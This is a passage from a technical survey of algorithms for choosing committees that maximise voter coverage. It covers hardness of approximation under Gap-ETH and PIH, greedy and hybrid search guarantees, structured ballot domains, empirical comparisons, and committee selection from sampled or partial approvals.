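These results concern finding the best committee. *Tight Running Time Lower Bounds for Strong Inapproximability of Maximum k-Coverage* (Manurangsi, 2019) shows that no FPT algorithm can guarantee even 70% of OPT, under a strong assumption called the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH). Gap-ETH states that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm running in 2^(o(n)) time can distinguish satisfiable formulas with n variables from those in which every assignment leaves at least a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied. Here o(n) is any quantity that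 grows more slowly than n.

Under Gap-ETH, no algorithm that runs in T(k) × N^(o(k)) time, for any function T, guarantees 1 − 1/e + ε of OPT, even if some k candidates cover every voter. Trying every committee takes about N^k time, so Dudycz and colleagues conclude that exhaustive search is essentially the best way to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of OPT.

The bound comes from the size of the election that Manurangsi builds from a formula. Each seat corresponds to a set of n/k variables, up to a constant factor, and each candidate for the seat is an assignment to those variables, so there are about 2^(n/k) candidates per seat. An algorithm that took N^(o(k)) time on this election would take 2^((n/k) × o(k)) = 2^(o(n)) time, which Gap-ETH rules out.

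The difficult part is making the gap large enough without adding seats. Earlier proofs used parallel repetition, which squares the number of seats each time, so after one repetition the exponent is only about √k. Manurangsi instead gives each seat a random-looking set of variables that overlaps with the other seats' sets. He proves that if the chosen assignments agree often enough where their sets overlap, a single assignment to all n variables mostly agrees with many of them.

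### What the refutation of ETH changes

The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026 also refuted Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides whether formulas are satisfiable can also distinguish the two kinds of formula. Manurangsi's proof is still valid, but its premise is false, so it no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, and nobody has used the new algorithms to find better committees. According to *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026), many questions about optimal algorithms that ETH or Gap-ETH had settled are open again.

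Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It states that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time, for any ε > 0. SH may still be true, because the new algorithms only reduce the exponent from n to about n log log n/√(log n), and that reduction is by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n. Many older lower bounds still hold under SH with slightly smaller exponents. Distinguishing the two kinds of formula also remains hard under SH, because a theorem of Irit Dinur shows how to create the gap while making formulas only slightly longer.

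But the same proof does not establish Manurangsi's bound under SH. An algorithm that beat 1 − 1/e in N^(√k) time would distinguish the two kinds of formula in about 2^(n/√k) time. With 100 seats, the exponent is a tenth of n. SH allows any such constant saving, and k has to stay small compared with n because T(k) can grow arbitrarily fast.

For finding the best committee exactly, a closer replacement is Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis, which Molter discusses. It states that no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(k log k)) time whether a network whose members are arranged in k rows and k columns has a clique with one member from each row. Trying all k^k choices takes 2^(O(k log k)) time. If the hypothesis holds, Clique has no algorithm that runs in F(k) × N^(o(k)) time for any computable F, and by the translation above, neither does finding the best committee.

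### The Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis

The main remaining candidate for proving that approximation is hard is the Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis (PIH). It concerns puzzles with k variables, each with many possible values, and constraints on pairs of variables. PIH states that, for some fixed ε > 0, it is W[1]-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies every constraint from those where every assignment violates at least a share ε of them. It would play the role for FPT algorithms that the PCP theorem plays for polynomial-time ones, and it implies that beating the ratio 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount is W[1]-hard.

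Karthik C. S., Lee and Manurangsi (2024), in *On Equivalence of Parameterized Inapproximability of k-Median, k-Max-Coverage, and 2-CSP*, proved the converse. If guaranteeing a share 1 − δ of OPT is W[1]-hard for some fixed δ, then PIH holds, at least under randomised translations. Their proof turns an election into puzzles:

1. Reduce the electorate to a random sample of voters that preserves the gap. For fixed k, a multiple of log m voters is enough.
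2. Split the sample into a fixed number of groups.
3. Create one variable per seat, whose value is a candidate, and one variable per group, whose value records which members cover which voters in the group. The groups are small enough that this record has only polynomially many possible values.
4. Add constraints that check each record against the ballots of the chosen candidates.

Together the two directions imply that if it is W[1]-hard to guarantee 99.9% of OPT, then it is also W[1]-hard to guarantee 64%. Researchers therefore can't prove a modest limit first and improve it later, because even the modest limit would prove PIH. Without assuming PIH, Karthik C. S. and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a fraction 1 − 1/ρ(k) of OPT is W[1]-hard for any computable ρ that grows without bound, however slowly. So unless FPT = W[1], no FPT algorithm has a guarantee of this form, which approaches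 100% as committees grow.

In 2024 they called PIH a major open question. The strongest evidence for it was a proof by Guruswami and others that the puzzle problem cannot be solved in FPT time if ETH holds, but ETH can no longer be assumed either.

| Assumption | Consequence for committees | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time algorithm beats 1 − 1/e | Unproved |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | No FPT algorithm always finds the best committee | Unproved |
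| k × k Clique Hypothesis | Finding the best committee takes about N^k time, up to a constant factor in the exponent | Unproved |
| PIH and FPT ≠ W[1] | No FPT algorithm beats 1 − 1/e | Unproved |
| Gap-ETH | Beating 1 − 1/e takes about N^k time, up to a constant factor in the exponent | False |

### Searching for some members and picking the rest greedily

As one compromise between greedy selection and exhaustive search, Skowron and Faliszewski propose trying every possible choice of s members, filling the other k − s seats greedily each time, and keeping the best committee. That committee covers at least 1 − (1 − s/k)/e of OPT.

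The proof starts with the s members of the best committee who together cover the most voters. They cover at least s/k of OPT, and the search tries this group at some point. Greedy selection then covers at least 1 − 1/e of what the rest of the best committee would add.

They also analyse the opposite order, in which greedy selection fills the first k − s seats and an exact search fills the rest. The table compares the guarantees for 100 candidates and ten seats.

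| Seats filled by search | Combinations to try | Search first | Greedy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 4,950 | 70.6% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 77.9% | 67.1% |
| 6 | 1.2 billion | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| 8 | 186 billion | 92.6% | 83.6% |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 100% | 100% |

Searching before greedy selection is better because greedy selection can then adapt to each combination, while a later search cannot undo bad early picks. However, searching first requires a separate greedy run for each combination. Searching second could still be worthwhile with an exact method much faster than trying every combination.

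To beat 1 − 1/e by ε, the search has to fill about eεk ≈ 2.7εk seats. Three seats are enough to guarantee 68% in a 22-seat committee, and the number of combinations then grows as m³. The exponent is much smaller than k but still proportional to it, which is consistent with Manurangsi's bound.

### When one can observe only scores

Computing time matters much less when a method has no access to the ballots and can only request the scores of groups of candidates. Nemhauser and Wolsey's limit of 1 − 1/e for such methods holds even with unlimited computation between requests, as long as k grows with the number of candidates and the number of requests is polynomial.

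Suppose a secret committee H has the highest possible score, which we set to 1. One can design a submodular score that depends only on a group's size unless the group contains a substantial share of H. Any other group of j candidates scores about 1 − (1 − 1/k)^j, so we learn nothing about H from its score.

With 100,000 candidates and 1,000 seats, a committee chosen without knowledge of H contains about ten members of H on average. The chance that it contains 100 or more is below one in 10^60. A method that never guesses a committee with that many members of H ends up with a score of about 1 − 1/e. This limit does not apply when there are few seats, because a method can then request the score of every committee.

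### Adding seats

The proof of greedy selection's guarantee still works if greedy selection continues past k picks. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap between its coverage and OPT, the coverage of the best k-member committee. After c × k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^(ck) × OPT, which is at most e^(−c) × OPT.

| Greedy picks | Guaranteed share of the best k-member coverage |
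|---|---|
| k | 63.2% |
| 1.5k | 77.7% |
| 2k | 86.5% |
| 3k | 95.0% |
| 5k | 99.3% |

In the 27-voter election, greedy selection may start with the three rivals and cover 19 voters. The next three picks, Y, Z and X, raise coverage to 22, 25 and then 27. This six-seat committee covers every voter, as the best three-seat committee would.

Adding seats can improve the guarantee with much less computation than searching first. With 100 candidates and k = 10, searching first takes more than a billion greedy runs to guarantee 85%, while a single greedy run with 20 seats guarantees nearly 88%.

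The bound is also useful when the number of seats is fixed. A greedy committee of 20 covers at least 87.8% as many voters as the best ten candidates could. If ten candidates could cover nearly everyone, a greedy committee of 20 therefore loses little coverage compared with the best committee of 20.

### The fewest candidates that reach a target

One can instead fix a coverage target and look for the smallest committee that reaches it. If the target is to cover every voter, this is the set cover problem. For any target, greedy selection adds candidates until the committee reaches it.

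Suppose ten candidates could cover a million voters. The following numbers of greedy picks are always enough.

| Target | Sufficient greedy picks |
|---|---|
| 65% | 10 |
| 95% | 29 |
| 99% | 44 |
| 99.9% | 66 |
| Everyone | 119 |

For a target below 100%, the number of greedy picks needed does not depend on the size of the electorate. Covering a share 1 − η of voters takes at most about k × ln(1/η) picks, so each tenfold cut in the uncovered share requires about 2.3k more. Covering all n voters takes at most about k × (ln(n/k) + 1) picks, because at most k voters remain after k × ln(n/k) picks and each further pick covers at least one of them. In the example, covering the last thousand voters may take 53 picks, nearly as many as the first 999,000.

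Lin and Zheng (2026), in *Near-Logarithmic Inapproximability of Parameterized Set Cover*, describe a better way to finish. Once about log m voters remain, they have few enough subsets that one can compute the fewest candidates needed to cover each subset. This gives an optimal cover of the remaining voters in polynomial time, using at most k more candidates. In the example, one could switch when 20 voters remain, since they have only about a million subsets. At most 113 candidates would then be enough.

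More computing time seems to help little in finding the fewest candidates that cover every voter. Lin and Zheng prove that it is W[1]-hard to distinguish elections in which k candidates can cover everyone from those that need more than γk, where γ can be as large as a constant times log m/(k² log log m). For fixed k and a number of voters polynomial in m, this γ is within a factor of about log log m of what greedy selection achieves. So even an FPT algorithm can't improve much on greedy selection's logarithmic factor unless FPT = W[1]. Their proof needs neither ETH nor PIH, so this limit depends on a weaker assumption than the corresponding limit for coverage with k seats.

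### Whether another method could use extra seats better

With 2k seats, greedy selection guarantees 86.5% of the best k-member coverage. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm with c × k seats, for any fixed c, guarantees more than 1 − e^(−c) of that coverage. The proof combines the ln n threshold for set cover with the same repeated-runs argument that gave the limit for k seats.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always achieved at least 90% of the best k-member coverage with 2k seats. If k candidates can cover everyone, about ln n/ln 10 ≈ 0.434 ln n runs, each on the voters still uncovered, would reach full coverage with about 0.87k × ln n candidates, which is below the threshold of k × ln n. If the algorithm guaranteed exactly 1 − e^(−2) of the best coverage instead, it would take (ln n)/2 runs of 2k seats, which only matches the threshold.

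Feige's construction gives the same limit directly. If the formula is satisfiable, tQ members cover every voter. Suppose instead that every assignment leaves a share δ of the clauses unsatisfied, and that the committee has c × tQ members. Each block then has ct active members on average. If no two active members in the same block cover different parts of the same partition, the committee covers on average at most 1 − (1 − 1/t)^(ct) of a block. This bound approaches 1 − e^(−c) as t grows.

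The committee could cover noticeably more only if, in many blocks, two members covered different parts of the same partition. As in the original proof, some pair of provers would then agree too often, because the lower bound on their agreement depends on c, t and ε but not on s.

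## Ballots on which greedy does better than its guarantee

In the elections used in Feige's proof, the average voter approves 1/k of the candidates. If every voter approves a larger share, greedy selection guarantees more than 1 − 1/e. Other ballot patterns leave greedy selection's guarantee unchanged but make a different method fast enough to use.

### When every voter approves many candidates

Suppose every voter approves at least p of the m candidates. Skowron and Faliszewski obtain a guarantee for greedy selection by averaging over the candidates:

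(1) Suppose U voters are still uncovered at some stage. Their ballots contain at least pU approvals, all for candidates without seats.

(2) There are at most m such candidates, so at least one of them has pU/m or more uncovered supporters.

(3) Greedy selection picks a candidate with the largest gain, so at most (1 − p/m)U voters remain uncovered after the pick.

(4) After k picks, at most (1 − p/m)^k × n voters remain, which is at most e^(−pk/m) × n.

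Greedy selection therefore covers at least 1 − e^(−pk/m) of the electorate, and so at least that share of OPT. This bound exceeds 1 − 1/e when pk is greater than m. With 50 candidates, ten seats and at least ten approvals per voter, pk/m is 2 and the guarantee is 86.5%.

Only m − i candidates are left after i picks, so we can sharpen the bound. The last column of the table gives the sharper bound for 50 candidates and ten seats.

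| Approvals per voter, at least | pk/m | 1 − e^(−pk/m) | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 45.1% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 1 | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| 10 | 2 | 86.5% | 91.7% |
| 15 | 3 | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.7% |

With three approvals per voter, the general guarantee of 65.1% of OPT for ten seats is usually the more useful one.

The sharper bound equals the average coverage of a randomly drawn committee when every voter approves exactly p candidates. When ballots are long, most committees cover nearly all voters, so the high guarantee has little to do with greedy selection.

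Skowron and Faliszewski show that 1 − e^(−pk/m) can't be improved in general. In their construction, the voters form k equal groups, and each group has one candidate approved by all its members and nobody else, so these k candidates cover everyone. Each voter also approves p − 1 of the other m − k candidates, and every possible set of p − 1 appears once in each group. These other candidates draw support from all the groups, so greedy selection picks only them. With 50 candidates, ten seats and ten approvals per voter, it covers 94.8% of voters. If pk/m stays at 2 while k and m/k grow, the share falls towards 86.5%.

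These results are consistent with the earlier proof that the problem stays NP-hard when every voter must approve at least p candidates, because the padding in that proof adds so many candidates that pk/m never exceeds 1.

If every voter must approve a fixed share of the candidates, polynomial-time algorithms can reach any ratio below 1. Suppose the share is 10% and we want 95% of OPT. With 30 seats or more, greedy selection guarantees it. With fewer, we can try every committee, which takes polynomial time because the number of seats is bounded. But trying every committee of 29 is infeasible in practice, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest for mid-sized committees. For larger committees, greedy selection guarantees more than 95%, and with a million voters and 139 seats it covers everybody.

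### When voters approve only a few

Short ballots do not improve greedy selection's guarantee. In the 27-voter election, nobody approves more than two candidates, yet greedy selection can still reach only the lowest coverage its proof allows. The same construction gives this result for any number of seats. Short ballots do, however, help a method that searches among popular candidates.

Suppose no voter approves more than p candidates, and we want a share γ of OPT. Skowron and Faliszewski's Algorithm 1 keeps the ⌈2pk/(1 − γ) + k⌉ candidates with the most approvals and tries every committee of k of them. For γ = 0.9 and k = p = 4, it keeps 324 candidates and tries about 451 million committees.

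Such a shortlist is enough because the best committee loses little coverage when each member who is not on the shortlist is replaced with someone who is. Everyone on the shortlist has at least as many supporters as the member being replaced, so a swap can lose x voters only if each available replacement has at least x supporters who are already covered. The best committee and all the replacements together cover at most 2 × OPT voters, who cast at most 2p × OPT approvals. In the example, that is 8 × OPT approvals for 320 available candidates, so at least one candidate has at most OPT/40 supporters who are already covered, and four swaps lose at most a tenth of OPT.

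The size of the shortlist does not depend on the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a machine that scores a billion committees a second would need almost five days to try every committee of four, but half a second to try those drawn from the shortlist. The search time still rises steeply with k and p.

| Seats and approvals per voter | Shortlist for 90% of OPT | Committees to try | Time |
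|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 324 | 451 million | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 505 | 268 billion | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 726 | about 2 × 10^14 | 2.3 days |
| 10 | 2,010 | about 2.9 × 10^26 | 9 billion years |

Skowron and Faliszewski consider the algorithm feasible only up to about five seats and call it mostly a theoretical result. The guarantee may be too low. In their worst example for γ close to 1, the algorithm achieves 3/4 + γ/4 of OPT, which would be 97.5% for γ = 0.9.

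A more practical method suits elections in which some committee covers nearly everyone. It picks an uncovered voter at random, tries each candidate that voter approves, and repeats until the seats are full. One search examines at most p^k committees, where p is the largest number of candidates any voter approves and k is the number of seats. The method runs many searches and keeps the best committee.

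This method limits the number of voters left out, for example to at most twice as many as the best committee leaves out. If at any point the best committee also leaves out more than half of the uncovered voters, the members chosen so far already meet this limit. Otherwise, a random uncovered voter has at least an even chance of approving someone on the best committee, and one of the branches seats that person. A search therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2^k. For k = p = 4, 74 searches succeed with 99% probability and examine about 19,000 committees. For k = p = 10, the same probability requires examining about 4.7 × 10^13 committees, which takes 13 hours. No polynomial-time algorithm can offer such a guarantee unless P = NP, but this method does not run in polynomial time when k grows, because p^k is then not polynomial.

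### Candidates on a line

In some elections, we can order the candidates so that every voter approves a consecutive run of them. The candidates might be politicians ordered from left to right, or meeting times in a day. These elections form the candidate-interval domain, where a polynomial-time algorithm finds the best committee.

The algorithm fills the seats from left to right. Suppose candidate i was the last to get a seat and j, further right, is next. A voter who approves j and any earlier member must also approve i, because i lies between them or is that member. The newly covered voters are therefore those who approve j but not i, and the members before i do not matter. Writing g(i, j) for their number and F(s, j) for the highest coverage of s members of whom j is the rightmost, we have

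F(s, j) = the largest value of F(s − 1, i) + g(i, j) over all i to the left of j.

Once the values g(i, j) are known, filling ten seats from 1,000 candidates takes about five million such sums, instead of checking all 2.6 × 10^23 possible committees.

The ten-voter election belongs to this domain because every ballot is an unbroken run in the order C, A, B, D, such as {C, A} for voter 4 and {A, B, D} for voter 6. C covers five voters. With C in the first seat, the algorithm compares the possible second members. A and B would each add three voters and D would add five, so C and D cover all ten, one more than greedy selection does.

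The order alone does not improve greedy selection's guarantee. Take the order X, R, Y and four voters with ballots {X}, {X, R}, {R, Y} and {Y}. Each candidate has two supporters. If R wins the tie for the first of two seats, greedy selection covers three voters, while X and Y would cover four. Greedy selection therefore reaches 75% of the best possible coverage, the lowest share it can reach with two seats.

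In *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules*, Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) credit the earlier algorithm, which takes about n × m² steps, to Betzler, Slinko and Uhlmann. The new algorithm takes roughly n × m steps, ignoring factors that grow slowly, because the best choice of i never has to move left as j moves right, so it can skip most pairs. It also handles voters who rank the candidates, as long as each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the favourite. For approval ballots, Sornat and colleagues point out that Schieber's algorithm takes only slightly more than n steps if the order is known and each ballot lists just the two ends of its run. With 10,000 voters and 1,000 candidates, n × m² is 10 billion, n × m is 10 million and n is 10,000.

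Real ballots may fit a line except for a few candidates, such as new politicians whom voters don't yet know how to place. If removing d candidates makes all the ballots fit, we can try every choice of winners among those d and fill the other seats with the algorithm for the line. With ten such candidates, this takes at most 1,024 runs of that algorithm.

### Why ranked ballots are easier

Chamberlin and Courant's original rule uses Borda points, which fall by one with each place in a voter's ranking. Munagala, Shen and Wang (2021) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Multiwinner Elections and the Chamberlin-Courant Rule* that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 2/(k + 1) of the best possible score under this rule when the top candidate gets m points and the bottom one gets 1.

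| Seats | Approvals, greedy | Borda, greedy | Borda, Banzhaf algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |

The Banzhaf algorithm also fills one seat at a time, each time choosing the candidate who would give the best average result if the remaining seats were filled at random. *Effective Heuristics for Committee Scoring Rules* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a heuristic based on cooperative game theory. Munagala and colleagues proved that its ratio of 1 − 1/(k + 1) is the best any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error. Their proof starts from Feige's elections.

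Borda points make the problem easier for the same reason that long approval ballots do. A voter who ranks 1,000 candidates gives each of the top 100 at least 90% of the maximum points. If we treat those 100 as approved and fill 50 seats greedily, pk/m is 5, so at least 99.3% of voters get a member from their top 100, and the committee earns over 89% of the highest conceivable score. A voter who approves only three candidates gives the other 997 nothing, so a committee without any of those three earns nothing from that voter, even if it includes the voter's fourth choice.

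Part of the difference comes from how the score measures success. With 100 candidates and ten seats, the average voter ranks the best member of a randomly drawn committee about ninth, since the expected rank is (m + 1)/(k + 1). Greedy selection guarantees an average rank of at most twice that, about 18th, and Munagala and colleagues constructed an election in which it comes close to this limit. A voter represented by their 18th choice still contributes 83% of the maximum score, even if another committee would have given nearly everyone their first choice. These ratios are therefore much less reassuring for someone who wants voters to get their favourites.

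### Checking the result of a particular election

A guarantee that holds for all ballots of a certain type may still be far below what greedy selection achieved on the ballots at hand. The upper bound that accompanied the proof of the 1 − 1/e guarantee can narrow the gap. For any set S of candidates, OPT is at most

cov(S) + the sum of the k largest marginal gains after S.

We can compute this bound after every greedy pick and keep the lowest value. In the ten-voter election it develops as follows.

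| Stage | Voters covered | Two largest gains | Upper bound on OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pick | 0 | 7 and 6 | 13 |
| After A | 7 | 2 and 1 | 10 |
| After A and D | 9 | 1 and 0 | 10 |

The lowest bound is 10, which certifies that greedy achieves at least 90% of OPT. Using k times the largest gain instead of the sum of the k largest gains would be simpler, but it would raise the lowest bound to 11 and reduce the certified share to 82%.

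The bound takes almost no extra computation, because greedy selection computes these gains anyway. In a larger election, suppose ten picks have covered 900 of 1,000 voters and the ten largest remaining gains add up to 30. Then OPT is at most 930, so greedy selection has covered at least 900/930 of OPT, or about 96.8%.

A committee can be optimal even when its certificate is weak. In the election with nine candidates, three seats and one voter approving each trio, every committee covers 64 voters, so greedy selection is optimal. But the lowest upper bound, computed before the first pick, is 84, which certifies only 76% of the optimum. The linear program never gives a looser bound than this, so it is worth solving when the certificate is too weak, although here it also gives 84. If its bound is also too weak, only an exact solver can show how close the committee is to optimal.

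In a public election, a gap between the result and the bound could cause a dispute, because a losing party might find a better committee after the announcement. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko (2013), in *Achieving Fully Proportional Representation*, suggest two remedies. The law could name the approximation algorithm, which then becomes the voting rule. Alternatively, the electoral commission could publish the ballots with its committee and adopt any better committee submitted before a deadline.

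### Measurements on approval ballots

*A Quantitative Analysis of Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2018) compares greedy selection with the optimum on two sets of elections. The first set has 500 random elections with 20 candidates, 50 voters and five seats, in which each voter approves two to five candidates. The second has 243 elections with three to seven seats, based on real rankings from the PrefLib archive. Lackner and Skowron turned these rankings into approvals by assuming that voters approve everyone in their top few places.

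They left out elections in which coverage and approval totals hardly conflict. In every election they kept, the most approved candidates reached at most 90% of the best coverage, and the committee with the best coverage had at most 90% of the highest approval total. This probably removed many elections that are easy for greedy selection. They plot the ratios instead of listing them, and describe greedy selection's coverage as almost optimal on both sets.

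That is much better than the 67.2% guaranteed for five seats, and long ballots can't explain it, since pk/m is only 0.5 in the random elections. The worst cases need rivals who draw evenly on the supporters of every member of the best committee, a pattern random ballots rarely produce. However, 20 candidates and five seats allow only 15,504 committees, so a computer can find the best one immediately. We learn little from the experiment about elections too large to solve exactly, where an approximation would matter most.

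In *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues (2024) used larger elections, with 100 candidates, 100 voters and ten seats. They generated 1,000 elections from each of six sources, including real participatory budgeting votes, in which residents choose public projects. They checked whether the greedy and optimal committees treat groups of voters proportionally, but did not measure coverage ratios.

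One of their tests is extended justified representation. In every group that makes up at least ℓ/k of the voters and agrees on at least ℓ candidates, at least one voter must approve ℓ or more committee members. Both methods always satisfy the case ℓ = 1, which is called justified representation.

| Source of ballots | Greedy committees that pass | Optimal committees that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on one central ballot | 100% | 61% |
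| Variations on ten separate ballots | 88% | 85% |
| Ten parties | 6% | 4% |
| Voters and candidates on a line | 99% | 98% |
| Voters and candidates on a plane | 99% | 98% |
| Participatory budgeting | 100% | 100% |

The greedy committees pass at least as often in every row. The large difference in the first row is probably due to ties. When most voters approve similar candidates, many committees cover everyone, and an exact method may return any of them. Greedy selection starts with the most popular candidate, who is likely to satisfy large groups, so an optimal committee may be no better than the greedy one when there are ties. In the elections on a line, each voter approves every candidate within a fixed distance. These elections therefore belong to the candidate-interval domain, so a fast exact method was available for them.

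### Measurements on ranked ballots

Experiments with rankings are more common, but they use Borda scores, so their ratios don't directly measure coverage. Skowron and colleagues tested several approximation algorithms on real and synthetic rankings, and the best ones always achieved at least 90% of the optimal score.

In *Drawing a Map of Elections*, Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues (2025) compared greedy selection with a method that starts with all the candidates and removes one at a time. They used 480 synthetic elections with 100 candidates and 100 voters, leaving out those where every voter could have their first choice on the committee. They measured a voter's dissatisfaction as the number of candidates the voter ranks above their favorite committee member. Their ratios compare the dissatisfaction under each method's committee with that under an optimal committee, so 1 is optimal and higher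 values are worse.

| Type of ranking | Greedy selection | Removing candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Variations on one ranking (Mallows model) | 1.037 | 1.053 |
| Positions in a ten-dimensional cube | 1.048 | 1.101 |
| Uniformly random | 1.142 | 1.170 |
| Positions on a plane | 1.188 | 1.131 |
| Positions on a sphere | 1.265 | 1.148 |
| Copies of earlier ballots (urn model) | 2.375 | 1.192 |

The urn model makes voters likely to repeat rankings that others have already cast, so a good committee can give most voters one of their top choices. The lowest possible dissatisfaction is then small, and a modest absolute loss produces a large ratio. If the average voter ranked one candidate above their favorite member of the best committee, a ratio of 2.375 would mean that they ranked 2.375 candidates, out of a possible 99, above their favorite member of the greedy committee. Greedy selection would still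 achieve 98.6% of the optimal satisfaction.

The choice of measure may also explain why two experiments disagree about random rankings. *Map of Elections* (2024) reports ratios, where higher is better, and all four algorithms it tests did worse on elections closer to uniformly random rankings. Szufa and colleagues measured dissatisfaction and found no strong link between an election's position on their map and the quality of the approximation.

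## Choosing a committee when approvals are sampled, missing or wrong

The guarantees so far assume that we know every approval. In practice, an organiser may hear from only some voters, or let each voter judge only some candidates, and some answers may be wrong.

### Asking a random sample of voters

If t voters drawn at random each fill in a complete ballot, the share of them that a committee covers is an estimate of the share of the electorate it covers. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. Here it implies that the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2ε²t). For one committee, 738 voters are enough to be 95% confident that the error is below 5 percentage points.

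To choose a committee, we need good estimates of coverage for all possible committees at once. Otherwise, among millions of committees, some would look much better in the sample than they are.

(1) The probability that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most the sum of each estimate's probability of being off by that much. This is called the union bound.

(2) There are "m choose k" committees, so the sum is at most (m choose k) × 2e^(−2ε²t).

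(3) This is at most δ if t ≥ ln(2 × (m choose k)/δ)/(2ε²).

With 50 candidates and five seats, there are 2,118,760 possible committees. For an error of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(84,750,400)/0.005, or about 3,650 voters. This is only about five times as many as for a single committee, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of committees. It does not depend on the size of the electorate, so 3,650 voters are enough for a town or a country.

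| Candidates | Seats | Error in each estimate | Voters needed, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 points | 3,650 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 point | 91,280 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 points | 5,350 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 points | 6,690 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 points | 11,520 |

The committee with the highest coverage in the sample is then within 10 points of the true best. For example, if the true best covers 80% of the electorate, it covers at least 75% of the sample. The sample's winner must also cover at least 75% of the sample, and therefore at least 70% of the electorate. The winner's coverage in the sample tends to be too high, because the choice favours committees whose coverage happens to be higher in the sample than in the electorate. A fresh sample of another 738 voters would give a fair estimate.

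In the calculation, the same voter can be drawn twice. Kehne shows that drawing different voters is at least as good, since one can imitate repeated draws by sometimes reusing an earlier ballot. The formula doesn't apply to volunteers, because they may differ from other voters and recruiting more of them doesn't remove the difference.

Kehne also proves that, at ordinary confidence levels and with many more candidates than seats, every method needs on the order of k × log m/ε² ballots in the worst case to come within ε of the best coverage. The proof splits the electorate into k equal blocks, each with its own candidates. In every block, one candidate has the approval of slightly more than half the voters and the others have exactly half. A committee comes close enough to the best only if it includes the stronger candidate from at least three-quarters of the blocks. Finding that candidate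 takes about log m/ε² ballots from the block, and each ballot gives information about only one block, so the total grows by a factor of k. Ensuring justified representation by coming within 1/k² of the best coverage therefore takes on the order of k⁵ log m ballots.

Choosing from a sample is much easier when some committee covers the whole electorate, because that committee also covers everyone in the sample. A committee that leaves out at least 10% of the electorate covers all t sampled voters with probability at most 0.9^t. With 50 candidates and five seats, 167 sampled voters are enough to be 95% confident that no such committee covers the whole sample, so we can safely elect any committee that does. Kehne extends this argument to elections in which the best committee covers nearly everyone.

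Finding the best committee in the sample can still take too long, so we may have to use greedy selection on the sample. If all estimates are accurate to within 5 points, the greedy committee's coverage is at most about 8 points below the usual guarantee of 1 − 1/e of OPT. Error in the greedy committee's own estimate accounts for up to 5 of those points, and error in the best committee's estimate accounts for up to 63% of 5, or about 3. Kehne's version of greedy selection draws new ballots for every seat, so errors in earlier rounds can't affect later estimates. The total number of ballots is of the same order.

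### When each voter judges only a few candidates

Few people would judge 1,000 statements in an online discussion, so Lindeboom and colleagues count queries, where a query is one question to one voter about one candidate. Learning every approval takes n × m queries for n voters and m candidates, so they give each voter only a short list, for example of 20 candidates.

Asking each voter about a short list of candidates is enough to estimate how many supporters each candidate has. Estimating how many supporters two candidates share is harder, because the same voters must judge both.

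Suppose there are two seats and only ten of the m candidates have any supporters. Half the voters approve the same nine of these candidates, and the other half approve only the tenth. Each of the ten is therefore approved by half the voters, but any two of the nine cover only half the electorate, while the tenth and any one of the nine cover all of it. If no voter gives an opinion on more than one of the ten, we can't tell which is the tenth, and a random pair includes it only 20% of the time.

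If we fix all the lists in advance, two of the ten appear on the same list only by chance. With ten times as many candidates, this is about a hundred times less likely for any given list, so the number of lists has to grow with m². Lindeboom and colleagues use a larger version of this election to conclude that coming arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e takes on the order of m² queries if the queries are fixed in advance. Their construction applies only to guarantees above half of OPT, since a committee chosen without knowing any overlaps already covers half.

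The proof also requires the lists to stay short as m grows. Asking a random sample of voters for complete ballots also fixes the questions in advance, but it takes only about m × k log m/ε² queries. The m² limit therefore depends on both fixed questions and short lists.

Queries that depend on earlier answers avoid the limit. In the example, we could first find the ten candidates with supporters and then show all ten to a single voter, whose answers would reveal the tenth. Lindeboom and colleagues apply the same idea to greedy selection. For each seat, their algorithm works as follows:

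1. Divide the candidates without seats into lists, and add all current members to every list.
2. Show each list to a number of randomly chosen voters.
3. Estimate each candidate's marginal gain as the share of these voters who approve the candidate but no current member.
4. Give the seat to the candidate with the highest estimate.

To fill the fourth seat from 1,000 candidates, greedy selection requires only the overlaps between the three members already chosen and each of the other 997 candidates, not the overlaps among all 499,500 pairs. Putting the three members on every list provides those overlaps. If the number of seats is fixed and the best committee covers a fixed share of the electorate, the number of queries grows in proportion to m log m, where m is the number of candidates. No method can do much better than growth in proportion to m, because if only one candidate has supporters,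 we may have to ask about nearly every candidate to find that one.

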